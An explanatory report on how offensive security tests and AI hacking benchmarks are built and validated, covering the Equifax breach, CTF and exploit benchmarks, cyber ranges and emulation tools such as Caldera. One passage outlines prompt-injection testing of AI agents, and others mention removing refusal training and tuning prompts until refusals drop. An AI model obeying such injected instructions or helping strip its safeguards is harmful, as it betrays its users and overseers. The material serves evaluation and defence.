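# Offensive security benchmarks and attack simulation: how red-team tests are built, validated and reproduced

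## Terms and parts of an offensive security test

Offensive security is the practice of attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find out how well it would withstand an unauthorised attack. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders exploit the weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do, so that they can predict attacks and strengthen their defences against them. The people or tools that carry out the attack are the red team, and the defenders are the blue team. For most of the field's history, the red team consisted of human experts and the scripts they wrote. It can now also be an AI agent, a language model that repeatedly issues commands and reads their results.

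### The parts of a test

An offensive security test has five parts: an attacker, a target, rules and a budget, a grader, and a claim. The target can be anything from one flawed program to a company's live network. The rules and budget limit what the attacker may touch, what it knows at the start, and how much time or money it may spend. The grader, which can be code or a human judge, decides whether the attack succeeded and may give partial credit for milestones, the intermediate points of an attack. The claim is what someone concludes from the score, for instance that a payroll system is safe or that a new AI model is too weak at hacking to be a concern.

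In a test of an AI agent, the attacker is a model and its scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. The same model in a better scaffold is a different attacker, so a score measures the model and scaffold together.

The glossary entry *penetration testing*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects several official definitions. In one, assessors are "typically working under specific constraints". In another, they may also use all available documentation, including source code. A criminal works without these constraints and usually without the documents. The constraints can therefore make a test harder than a real attack, while the documents can make it easier, and these effects do not cancel out.

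### The stages of an intrusion

Most of the remaining terms describe what happens during a break-in and are easiest to learn from a real one. In 2017, intruders stole personal data on at least 145.5 million people from Equifax, one of the three large US credit-reporting companies. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, describes the sequence of events. GAO relied on what Equifax and its consultant reported and did not verify the company's security controls itself.

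In March 2017 a US government team published a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, common software for building web applications. Two days later unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw on a server that ran the company's website for disputing errors in credit files. A flaw that an attacker can use to do harm is called a vulnerability. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. Here the exploit was a program from an unknown source that let the intruders run commands on the server.

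Equifax identified the Struts flaw by its public name, CVE-2017-5638, as reported in Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018). The CVE Program's catalogue holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, so that two people can be sure they are discussing the same one, according to the programme's *About CVE* page.

The server was now a foothold, the first machine or account that an attacker controls inside a network. The attackers who entered in March took nothing. On 13 May, in what GAO treats as a separate incident, attackers entered the same website and found a store of personal data that also held unencrypted usernames and passwords. They used these to get into 48 databases unrelated to the website, beyond the 3 that belonged to it. Moving between systems in this way is called lateral movement, which MITRE, a US non-profit research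 organisation, defines as the techniques that adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network.

Privilege escalation means gaining higher-level permissions than one started with. In the textbook case, an intruder starts with an account that can do little more than serve web pages and ends up as the machine's administrator. GAO describes no such step on the Equifax server. But CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, includes accounts with access to a specific system among its examples of elevated access. By that standard, the stolen passwords gave the attackers both privilege escalation and lateral movement. This overlap between the labels matters when a grader has to award points for reaching a "stage".

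The attackers then ran about 9,000 database queries and sent the results out in small portions, inside encrypted traffic that looked normal. Equifax had a device for inspecting this traffic, but it was letting the traffic through unread because a digital certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. The attack lasted about 76 days.

In the Equifax breach, only the initial entry depended on a CVE. NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) repeats the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in the "computational logic" of software or hardware components. That definition excludes Equifax's readable passwords, expired certificate and missing barriers between databases, which were faults in how the company ran its systems. A test built only from CVEs would reproduce the break-in at the website but miss nearly everything that made the breach so damaging.

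MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of behaviour from real intrusions, can describe the rest. It records that behaviour at several levels. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an action, a technique as the "how", and a procedure as the specific way an attacker carried out the technique. At Equifax, getting credentials was a tactic, taking them from unprotected storage was a technique, and the specific queries that found them were the procedure. Tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include them all.

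The catalogue has grown since its first public release in May 2015, which had 96 techniques under 9 tactics, according to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018). Version 20 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE also rearranges the catalogue, and in April 2026 it split the tactic of evading defences into two (*Updates*, 2026). A claim that a test "covers 80% of ATT&CK" therefore needs a version number. Even then, the test may cover only some of the many procedures a technique can have, and Strom and colleagues warn against using the catalogue as a checklist.

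A test builder could recreate the Equifax intrusion in a cyber range, an isolated network of real or virtual machines built to be attacked. The range would need the flawed website, the databases behind it and the carelessly stored passwords. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task takes much less work to build. The builder picks one step, such as exploiting the website's flaw, and hides a string of characters (the flag) where only a successful attacker should be able to read it. Submitting the flag earns the point. The CTF loses the connections between steps that the range preserves, but its grader only has to compare two strings.

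### Kinds of test

People use the names of security tests loosely. Landauer, Mayer and colleagues (2024) complain in *Red Team Redemption* that "red teaming" is often used for other kinds of security test, especially penetration tests. The kinds differ in which parts of the test the organisers hold fixed. This matters because the result can only be informative about the parts they leave open.

| Kind of test | What stays fixed | What the test measures |
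|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The owner's system, the scope and the time allowed | Which weaknesses exist, and how far an attacker gets by combining them |
| Red-team exercise | An objective, such as reaching the customer records | Whether the organisation notices and responds, and what a breach would cost it |
| Adversary emulation | The attacker's behaviour, copied from a known group | Whether the defences detect or stop each step |
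| Simulation | A software model of a network and of what attacks do to it | How good an attacker's or defender's decisions are within that model |
| Benchmark | The tasks, the grader and usually the budget | How one attacker compares with another |

In a penetration test, the attackers may use any method within the rules to test the system. A red-team exercise also tests the people who defend it. The red team tells the defenders nothing in advance about its tactics, and under NIST's definition of a *red team exercise*, it comprehensively assesses the security of the whole organisation as well as its information system. This takes experienced staff a lot of time. As Landauer and colleagues point out, the expense often limits or prevents such exercises, and this is the main reason to use tools that automate parts of the attacker's work and can repeat it on demand.

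In adversary emulation, unlike in a penetration test, the attacker has to behave like a particular known group and has little freedom to improvise. Strom and colleagues distinguish emulation, which starts from intelligence about a specific adversary, from red-teaming, which pursues an objective without such intelligence while trying to stay undetected. NIST's definition of *red team* blurs this distinction because the team's role is to "emulate a potential adversary's attack", and it would exclude AI agents because the team is "a group of people". The broader sense, people or tools that attack a system with its owner's permission in order to test it, avoids both problems.

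"Simulation" has two meanings. Security staff say a red team simulates an adversary when it runs real attacks on real machines. In the strict sense, a simulator is a program that models a network and the effects of attacks, without using real machines or exploits.

Unlike all of these, a benchmark measures the attacker, by keeping the targets fixed and changing which attacker is tested. If an agent breaks into 60% of a benchmark's targets, a hospital learns very little about its own network, which was not among them.

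### Two senses of red-teaming

In AI, "red-teaming" has two meanings. Often it means attacking an AI system. Testers try to talk a model into giving help that it should refuse, or they plant text on a web page to hijack an agent that reads it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses the word this way and treats red-teaming separately from tests of what a model can do. In offensive security benchmarks, the AI system is instead the attacker, and the target is an ordinary computer system. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) organises its whole survey around this division, covering threats to agents and the use of agents in cyber offence and defence.

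A high success rate means that the AI system is badly protected if it is the target, but capable if it is the attacker.

The two can also be confused within a single test. If a model trained to decline hacking requests does badly as an attacker, it may lack the skill or it may have refused to try. Zhuo and colleagues argue that adversaries who control a model's weights can cheaply remove such training, so the difference matters greatly to anyone worried about misuse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore allows evaluators to adjust their prompts until refusals drop when they want the upper bound of a model's ability, provided they document each change.

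### Who uses a score, and for what

Offensive security tests have four common kinds of user. A company tests its defences to decide what to repair. An AI developer tests a new model to decide whether it is safe to release; *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites Burden and colleagues for the observation that developers and regulators both use capability tests for this decision. A government institute tracks how capability changes between model generations. A researcher compares agents, often to find out whether a new scaffold is better than the old one.

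If an agent attacks a copy of an Equifax-like network ten times and reaches the customer records in three of the runs, the company learns that a path to the records exists. But the 30% success rate doesn't show which steps its staff and monitoring would have caught, which is what the company most needs to know. The seven failures should reassure the model's developer only if the testers tried hard to get the best out of the model, because a better scaffold or a larger budget might have turned most of them into successes. A 30% success rate is also not obviously low. Zhuo and colleagues point out that an attacker who can try thousands of targets at little cost profits even when most attempts fail.

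The institute needs to give the same test to next year's models, so it has to keep the solutions out of their training data and use tasks hard enough that the best models do not all score close to 100%. For the researcher, ten runs per agent are too few. For example, the researcher's agent might succeed three times out of ten and a rival five times. If the two agents were equally good and had eight successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap of two or more successes in about two out of three comparisons.

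Some of these needs conflict, so a bigger or more careful test would not satisfy everyone. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants every model scored the same way in all cases, but says that whether prompts and settings should be uniform depends on the test's purpose. A researcher comparing models may want identical conditions for each, while a developer looking for the worst case wants the conditions that suit its own model best, which differ from model to model. NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", and describes consistent practices for validity and reproducibility as only beginning to emerge.

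How far a score can be trusted depends on the test's validation and reproducibility. Validation means checking that the test measures what its builders claim: an attacker with the relevant ability can solve the task, one without it cannot, and the grader reports success if and only if the attack succeeded. A test is reproducible if someone else, working from what the builders have published, could set up the same target, run the same attacker under the same rules and get the same result, allowing for chance variation. A published score alone does not show whether anyone has checked either.

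## Choosing a test that fits the question

The first decision is which family of test to use, because a valid and reproducible test can still fail to measure what its user wants to know.

### Six families of test

The families of tests range roughly from cheap and artificial to expensive and realistic: knowledge questions, CTF tasks, tasks built on known vulnerabilities, multi-host cyber ranges, attack-and-defence contests, and authorised tests on live networks.

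Knowledge tests are exams, usually multiple-choice, in which the model issues no commands and attacks nothing. *CyberCertBench* (2026), which tests models on material from professional security certifications, notes that multiple-choice questions are easy to measure and scale up. One large set, CyberMetric, has about 10,000 questions on subjects from cryptography to penetration testing, according to *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025). If each question offers four answers, a model that knows nothing about security still scores about 25% by guessing.

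In a CTF task, the agent has to act. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists Cybench, a set that AI companies often use, as having 40 tasks and an open-source licence. The agent knows that someone has hidden a weakness for it to find, but an attacker facing ordinary software doesn't know whether there is one. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that, for this kind of reason, CTF scores may overestimate how well an agent would do in a real engagement. However, CTF tasks are cheap to run. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) covers 240 of them from four benchmarks and caps each attempt at $3, so one attempt at every task costs at most about $720 per model.

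The third family uses flaws that people found and repaired in real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) collects 1,507 of them from 188 projects. In the standard task, the agent receives the source code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. To detect the crash, the builders compile both versions with a sanitizer, a tool that halts the program when it mishandles memory. Comparing the two versions establishes that the agent triggered the flaw in question, but a crash by itself gives an attacker no control over the machine.

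*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the step after CyberGym. The agent is given an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into a working exploit, one that runs code with privileges the attacker should not have. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. To succeed, the agent must submit a protected flag, and a second AI agent must confirm that the first used the intended flaw. This is much more expensive than a CTF. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 for one attempt at the whole set. A third benchmark in this family, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), has 920 vulnerabilities and also tests whether agents can discover and repair the flaws.

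Cyber ranges add a network to the test. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues criticized existing benchmarks for leaving out steps such as exploit chaining, where one successful attack opens the way to the next. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests such steps with 8 networks containing 156 internal hosts. Some services on these hosts have no flaw, so the agent must work out which machines are worth attacking. It also has to reuse stolen credentials and reach machines it cannot contact directly.

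In an attack-and-defence contest, two sides run copies of the same vulnerable service. Each attacks the other's copy while repairing its own and keeping it running. On the ten machines that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues built, a side earns 100 points for capturing an ordinary user's flag, 200 for the administrator's, and 13 for each round in which its own service stays up. An agent can therefore lose to a weaker attacker that is better at repairs.

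Only an authorised test on a live network includes the organisation's real staff, real monitoring and accumulated mistakes. The organisation can hardly publish that network for others to attack. It will also fix whatever the testers find, so the next attacker faces a different network.

A test can be realistic in one respect and not in another, however. ExploitGym uses the real Linux kernel but only one machine at a time, while a range can have dozens of machines with flaws that its builders chose. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, has a suite called FrontierCyber that is also hard to rank by realism. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it sets the model against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted vulnerability. The products are as real as those on a live network, but no organisation is defending them.

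| Family | What a pass shows | What it cannot show | Example and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model recognises correct statements about security | Whether it can carry out an attack | CyberMetric: about 10,000 questions |
| CTF tasks | The agent can find and use a weakness in a puzzle | Whether it could do so in large, ordinary software | Cybench: 40 tasks |
| Known vulnerabilities | The agent can trigger or exploit a documented flaw in real software | Whether it could get from that program to the rest of a network | CyberGym: 1,507 flaws to trigger; ExploitGym: 898 exploitation tasks |
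| Multi-host ranges | The agent can link several steps across machines | Whether a real organisation would have stopped it | AgentCyberRange: 8 networks, 156 internal hosts |
| Attack-and-defence contests | The agent beat one opponent under time pressure | How good either side is in absolute terms | CAIBench: 10 machines |
| Authorised live tests | This attacker could get through these defences at that time | Whether it would succeed elsewhere, or here after repairs | No open example, since the target is someone's working network |

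These tests all concern attacks on ordinary computer systems. Testing an AI application, such as an assistant that reads its user's email, requires a different attacker, target and grader. The attack is usually text. Xu and colleagues describe one underlying weakness as a failure to separate instructions from data, so that an agent follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. Three open-source projects use different methods. Nvidia's garak sends a model batches of prepared attack prompts and runs detectors on the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT can also have a second model write the attacks and adapt them over a conversation, while a separate scorer rates the answers. AgentDojo, released in 2024 by researchers led by ETH Zurich, hides hostile instructions in the material that an agent reads while it works for a user. The release had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Its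 grader inspects the simulated environment afterwards to check whether the agent did the user's task and whether it also did the attacker's, which is firmer evidence than a judgement about the wording of a reply.

### How far one family predicts another

If scores in the different families of tests rose and fell together, everyone could use the test that is cheapest to run. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues at Alias Robotics checked whether they do by running several families on overlapping sets of models. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the open models Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and two of the company's own models, alias0 and alias1. They report about 70% success on knowledge tests but only 20–40% in multi-step attack-and-defence scenarios, and conclude that knowing about security does not imply being able to attack or defend.

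The conclusion is probably right, but those two figures are weak support for it because they measure different things. The first is the share of answers that were correct. The second is the share of machines that a model won in 20-minute matches against another model, and 40–50% of the machines ended in a tie. Two models cannot both win more than half of the machines, so even two excellent attackers could have had win rates of 20–40% against each other.

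The same paper's results for individual models are more convincing. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 scored almost the same on CyberMetric (88% and 87%), so those scores would have been little help in choosing between them, yet GPT-5 solved 28% of the Cybench tasks and Qwen3-32B only 10%. Similarly, alias0 beat alias1 on another knowledge test, SecEval, by 78% to 72%, but solved less than half as many Cybench tasks (14% against 31%). Alias Robotics has an interest in how its own models rank, but Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 come from other developers.

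All of these models have since been overtaken, but newer ones show similar gaps, even between neighbouring families of tests. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed a CyberGym score of 83.1% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. All seven CyberGym results on the site were self-reported and unverified. In ExploitGym, the same model succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks (17%), with two hours per task and standard defences switched off. The fairest comparison is with ExploitGym's 520 tasks on ordinary programs, most of whose flaws come from the CyberGym collection. The model succeeded on 107 of these (21%), even though ExploitGym supplies the kind of triggering input that CyberGym asks the agent to produce. The set-ups differed and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the gap does not measure the model's weakness alone. It is still far too wide to use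 a CyberGym score to estimate how often a model can build an exploit.

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, and found uneven progress over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On short, well-defined tasks, Astra averaged 100% in both network attacks and vulnerability research. In evasion (avoiding detection), it averaged 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%. On multi-stage scenarios, however, it averaged 59%, up from Sol's 27%. It solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, up from Sol's 34, but none of those Irregular had labelled Elite. Difficulty labels predicted little even within that suite, as both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

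A model that does well on short tests can struggle on long ones simply because errors compound. If an attack needs ten steps and an agent has an independent 90% chance of completing each, it will finish about 35% of the time. In practice the steps are not independent. An agent that recovers from its mistakes will do better than this, and one whose early mistakes spoil its later choices will do worse. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the company's multi-stage test, reports that models commonly handle individual tasks well but fail when they have to sequence them or repair their own errors. A test made of single tasks cannot show whether a model has this problem.

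### From the question to the test

Suppose that an AI developer wants to know whether its model can exploit known flaws unaided. The main test should then be ExploitGym rather than CyberGym, because the question is about exploitation. The developer must also decide what counts as "unaided", since a benchmark can give the agent help even when no human does. CyberGym has four levels of information. The lowest gives the agent only the source code, and the highest adds a description of the flaw, the location of the crash and the repair. By default, ExploitGym gives the agent a description of the flaw and the input that triggers it, but not the repair.

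How much the agent is told can matter more than the choice of model. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* cites a result in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of vulnerabilities when given their CVE descriptions and 7% without them. GPT-4 is an old model and the gap may have narrowed since, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was told. The developer in this example should probably supply the description and withhold the triggering input, which ExploitGym allows. As Wang, Shi and colleagues point out, public vulnerability reports often contain only text, so an attacker would have similar information.

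The developer must also decide which protections to leave on, both in the model and in the target. OpenAI's default safety filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym. That result is useful for judging the product as sold, but it doesn't show what the model could do if someone got around the filters. Wang, Schiller and colleagues also tested the target's defences by repeating the tasks that each model had solved with standard defences enabled. Claude Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The lower figures are more relevant to up-to-date systems, though they may be slightly too low because nobody repeated the tasks that the models had failed.

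What counts as a success should also depend on the question. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in ExploitGym, but in 69 of those cases it got in through a flaw other than the one it had been given. The benchmark does not count those 69 as successes, which is correct if the question is about known flaws. If the developer wants to know whether the model can break into the program by any means, 226 is the better number.

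Finally, the developer should include some flaws that are newer than the model's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, another test of exploit-writing, but 39.0% on a new version that uses 20 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. OpenAI built the new version because models might have seen the older flaws in training. The drop does not prove that they had, since the new flaws may be harder and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. ExploitGym has a similar limitation, because its builders do not have a reference exploit for every one of its 898 tasks, so nobody knows the highest possible score. Agents solved 239 of the tasks across all the builders' runs.

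To test whether a model can take over a network from one foothold, testers need a range and should give the agent the foothold. If the agent has to break in first and fails, the testers won't learn what it could have done inside. Breaking in doesn't guarantee success inside, either. In the ranges of *RangeFactory* (2026), between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that gained a foothold failed at a later machine. AgentCyberRange has a track for this stage of an attack, but the track has only eight networks, so one more success moves the score by 12.5 percentage points. Testers should therefore run each network several times.

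Developers also need to decide whether anyone is defending the network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) sets AI attackers against AI defenders with access to the monitoring systems and administrator rights on the machines. Without defenders, a takeover shows that the agent could find and follow a path, but not whether someone would have interrupted it. A failure is more informative, because an agent that cannot take over an undefended network with a generous budget is unlikely to take over the same network when it is defended.

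The solutions to a public range may also end up in training data. Irregular keeps the CyScenarioBench scenarios private for this reason, but outsiders then cannot check whether the tasks are sound. A developer with access to both kinds could run the private one to inform its own decision and the public one to produce results that others can examine.

The third question is whether a company's monitoring would detect a particular technique, such as an intruder logging in with stolen passwords. An AI agent is a poor attacker for this test because, if no alarm sounds, the agent may have used the technique undetected or may have found another way in. A script that performs the technique the same way each time removes this doubt and costs far less to repeat. The company should count the test as passed only if an alert reached someone who could act on it.

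The script should run against the company's actual monitoring, even if that takes careful planning to avoid disrupting the business. An engineer copying Equifax's network for a test would probably have given the traffic-inspection device a valid certificate, and the copy might then have detected an attack that the real network missed. The company should also try more than one procedure for the technique, because an alarm triggered by a hundred password attempts in a minute may not go off when an intruder logs in once with the right password.

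## Replaying a known attacker with scripted tools

To check whether monitoring would detect a known attacker, testers must turn a description of that attacker's behaviour into commands that run on real machines. Adversary emulation tools store these commands and run them on request. Caldera, created by MITRE, can run whole sequences of actions. Atomic Red Team is a library of small tests that each perform a single technique.

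### How a technique becomes a running attack

Caldera consists of a central server and small programs that testers install on the machines they want to attack. Its documentation calls these programs agents, although they contain no language model. The server sends an agent a command, and the agent runs it and returns the output.

The basic unit is an ability, which is one command that performs a technique, plus whatever the command needs. For example, an ability that compresses a folder of sensitive files needs the folder's location as a parameter, and has the requirement that an earlier action found the folder. It should also have a clean-up command that deletes the compressed copy. If the copy stayed on the machine, the next run would start from a different state and the two results would not be comparable.

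The test builder arranges abilities into an adversary profile, which approximates the behaviour of one attacker. A planner then chooses what to run next. It can simply follow the list, or it can work towards a goal. Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2026), in *Bounty Hunter*, describe how Caldera's Look Ahead Planner does the latter: the user assigns rewards to certain actions, and the planner favours actions that lead to them. Their own planner, a plug-in for Caldera, scores an action *a* that lies *d* steps ahead as

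f(a, d) = r(a) × g^d + max f(b, d + 1)

where r(a) is the action's own reward, g is a discount factor below 1, and the maximum is over the actions *b* that *a* makes possible. Suppose the goal is to copy the sensitive folder out of the network. The goal has a reward of 1,000, every other action has a reward of 1, and g is 0.4. Copying the folder out then scores 1,000, compressing it scores 1 + 400 = 401, and finding it scores about 161. The planner runs the highest-scoring action whose requirements it can meet. At the start it can only look for the folder, so it does that first despite the low score.

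After the run, the defenders compare the log of actions with their alerts. An action is a gap in detection only if it ran and produced no alert. If a profile has twelve actions and the monitoring raised alerts for seven, the other five may not all be gaps. Antivirus software may have blocked one without alerting anyone, and another may never have started because its requirement was not met.

Atomic Red Team has no planner. According to Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues, it covers 14 of ATT&CK's 15 tactics, which makes it convenient for checking whether a particular alert works. Caldera has a larger library of over 1,700 actions, but they all cover what an attacker does after breaking in, because the testers have already installed the agent. A standard Caldera replay of the Equifax breach would therefore begin on the web server and skip the Struts exploit.

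MITRE has contributed Caldera to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. Caldera entered Apache's Incubator, a trial stage for projects that are not yet full Apache projects, on 19 December 2025, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Caldera Project Incubation Status*. The Foundation's *Caldera* (2026), a collection of progress reports, records that in April a mentor suggested considering the project's retirement because the team would not use Apache's mailing lists. By August the code had moved to Apache and another mentor saw steady progress, but there was still no Apache release. Anyone publishing a Caldera test should therefore state the exact version of the code and plug-ins they used.

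### What the description of an attacker leaves out

A technique can have many procedures, so a test builder has to choose one and fill in its details before the test can run. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in ATT&CK-in-STIX* (Ferraz, Sonaglio and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this information ATT&CK's machine-readable data contains.

Two kinds of record in the data might serve as a script. A campaign record lists the techniques that investigators saw in one operation, and a group record combines what they have seen a group do over the years. Only 43.0% of the 691 techniques and sub-techniques appear in any campaign. Group records cover more, with an average of 26.0 techniques for each group that has any. But they merge separate operations, so a script that ran all of a group's techniques might combine some that the group never used in the same attack.

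Ferraz and colleagues then looked for families of similar campaigns that could be used to build a reusable template. They represented each campaign as a row of ones and zeros showing which techniques it used, and used an algorithm to group similar rows. They rated the groups with the silhouette coefficient, which is close to 1 when campaigns are much more like others in their own group than those in the nearest other group, and close to 0 when the groups overlap. The best values were between 0.03 and 0.05, so there were no distinct families.

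They also looked for sequences of techniques that many campaigns share. The campaign records don't include the order of the techniques, so the researchers sorted them by ATT&CK's usual arrangement of tactics. The shared sequences were short, and randomly generated campaigns produced similar ones. Real attackers may still have common routines, but nobody can recover them from these records without knowing the original order.

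The records also lack the parameters, the privileges each step needs and the conditions for success, so more complete lists of techniques would not solve the problem. One of the researchers' examples is ShadowRay, a campaign against exposed installations of Ray, software that spreads computing work across many machines. ATT&CK lists ten techniques for it. For the break-in, the structured data identifies the technique as exploiting a public-facing application and links it to exposed Ray services. An analyst must add which part of the service to contact, what to send, what access the attacker has at that point, and which response means the attack worked. The steps that gather information about a machine were easier, and most needed only ordinary operating-system commands.

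Two competent analysts could therefore write different ShadowRay scripts that both agree with the ATT&CK record, and one script might trigger an alert that the other does not. Ferraz and colleagues document everything the analyst adds so that readers can separate evidence about the attacker from the analyst's assumptions. An attack involving several machines requires more assumptions. For Soft Cell, a larger intrusion, the analyst also had to decide each machine's role, how traffic passed between the machines and when the attacker gained higher privileges.

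Writing some command for each technique is fairly easy. The researchers produced single-step Caldera abilities for 659 of the 691 techniques. Language models can do part of this work. In one experiment, model-written procedures ran successfully for 38 of 101 techniques without an analyst's help, and most failures came from small errors in configuration or parameters. But a command can run without errors and still differ from what the attacker did.

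The same caution applies to the researchers' check of eight ready-made attack workflows. All eight reached their final step, with 109 successful links (executed actions) in total and 7 to 24 per workflow. The eight campaigns include 101 techniques, so the total appears to be one link per technique plus a closing step for each workflow. The laboratory had one attacking machine and three targets, all containers, a lightweight kind of virtual machine. The researchers gave the targets the vulnerabilities the attacks needed and rebuilt the containers to an identical state whenever they repeated a run.

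A workflow should succeed under those conditions. The result shows that the scripts have no obvious errors and that this laboratory can run them consistently, which is useful to anyone who wants to repeat the test. Showing that the scripts resemble the real campaigns would require comparing them with evidence from the original victims, such as the order, timing and exact form of the commands. The researchers did not attempt this comparison, and they say that the runs are not historical reproductions.

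A fair measure of resemblance must also account for the target environment. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that testers should judge an emulation only against techniques that its environment makes possible, since a group's attacks on Android phones cannot appear in a range that has no Android phones. This is reasonable, but few techniques are possible in a very simple range, so a high score there is easy to get. Testers should report how many of the group's techniques they excluded, as well as the share of the remainder that they reproduced.

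### Whether the traces look like a real attacker's

In 2024, Landauer and colleagues compared nine open-source emulation tools by answering 80 questions about each tool's installation, community support, documentation, usability and features. They scored most answers from 0 to 3 and weighted the scores using a survey of security professionals. Caldera, Atomic Red Team and Metasploit, a large collection of ready-made exploits, ranked highest. The ranking predates Caldera's move to Apache. It mainly reflects how practical the tools are to use, and none of the five groups of questions was devoted to how closely an attack resembles a real one.

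Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues (2026) argue in *AttackMate* that tools like Caldera leave traces that a human attacker would not, partly because they run an agent on the target. Their own tool, AttackMate, needs no agent because it connects from outside, and it can type into interactive programs as a person would. The team ran three attacks with both Caldera and AttackMate and compared the targets' logs.

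| Attack | Traces left by Caldera | Traces left by AttackMate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining higher privileges by altering a file that the system runs automatically | The full text of the malicious change, and extra processes from starting the agent | A record that someone opened the file in an ordinary text editor |
| Recording network traffic | No record of the recording ending, or a visible timer that ended it | The same start and end records as in manual use |
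| Moving to a second machine with a password | Many very short logins, or two commands less than 0.1 seconds apart | One login session, with pauses set by the script's author |

These differences can affect a test's results. An alert that fires because two commands arrived within a tenth of a second would look like a successful detection of lateral movement, but a person typing the same commands wouldn't trigger it.

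The comparison is weaker evidence that AttackMate's attacks look human. The researchers did not have people carry out the attacks, so they had no human logs to compare with either tool's. They wrote the scripts for both tools themselves and chose attacks that are hard to reproduce realistically with conventional tools. They also acknowledge that Caldera could produce nearly identical traces with enough custom work, and that real attackers automate some of their steps. AttackMate's timing depends on the script author's guess about how long an attacker would spend reading and thinking.

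Other work supports the criticism of the older tools. Landauer and colleagues report that when Joakim Elgh carried out the same attacks by hand and with emulation tools in 2022, the tools generated significantly more log events. But they also cite a study by the developers of another tool, Lore, in which participants in a security exercise could not tell its attacks from those of a human red team.

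Emulation can also leave out part of the defence. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues note that common antivirus software, such as Windows Defender, blocks Caldera's default agent. Testers therefore often switch the antivirus off or add an exception for the agent, which removes from the test a defence that might have stopped the real attacker. If they leave it on and it blocks the agent, they learn that it recognises Caldera. In either case, testers should check what triggered each alert before counting it as a detection.

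### Varying the replay

Defenders who have seen a replay once can learn to recognise its exact sequence of actions. Bounty Hunter, a plug-in by Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues, can vary the attack by choosing actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen. The researchers tested it on a Windows network with two workstations and a domain controller, the server that manages the network's accounts. The attack's goal was to forge a credential that gives control of the whole network.

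In 1,000 runs, Bounty Hunter produced 999 different sequences, averaging 15.58 actions each. When the researchers raised the reward for the goal from 1,000 to 10,000, it produced 628 different sequences in 1,000 runs, and the average fell to 5.16 actions.

These numbers overstate how varied the attacks were. Reaching the goal takes four actions. The first has two versions and can come before or after the second, so there are only four shortest routes. Much of the remaining variety comes from actions unrelated to the goal. These may distract a trainee, but the other three necessary actions have no alternative versions, so a rule that reliably detects any one of those three would catch every successful run.

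Bounty Hunter can also emulate a quieter attacker. The researchers scored two versions of the first action for detectability, based on how many log entries and alerts each caused. The version that uses a well-known hacking script scored 2, and the one that uses built-in Windows tools scored 1.27. A single setting determines whether the planner prefers the noisier or the quieter version. The planner can only choose among actions that someone has already written and rated, whereas an AI agent can compose new ones.

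More variety also makes the attack less like the original attacker's. The test used 22 actions that the researchers derived from a MITRE emulation plan for APT29, an espionage group. But they replaced the original phishing email with password guessing, and the random planner changed the order of the steps, so the test used APT29's methods without replaying an APT29 operation. This may be an improvement for training, but two security products being compared should face the same attack. Bounty Hunter can repeat an attack because a fixed random seed makes the planner repeat its choices.

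### ATT&CK Evaluations

MITRE has used emulation to test commercial security products since 2018 in its ATT&CK Evaluations programme. *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade publication IT-Administrator, explains that MITRE replays a real group's documented behaviour with the same tools in the same order. For each step, MITRE records whether the product reported anything and how informative the report was.

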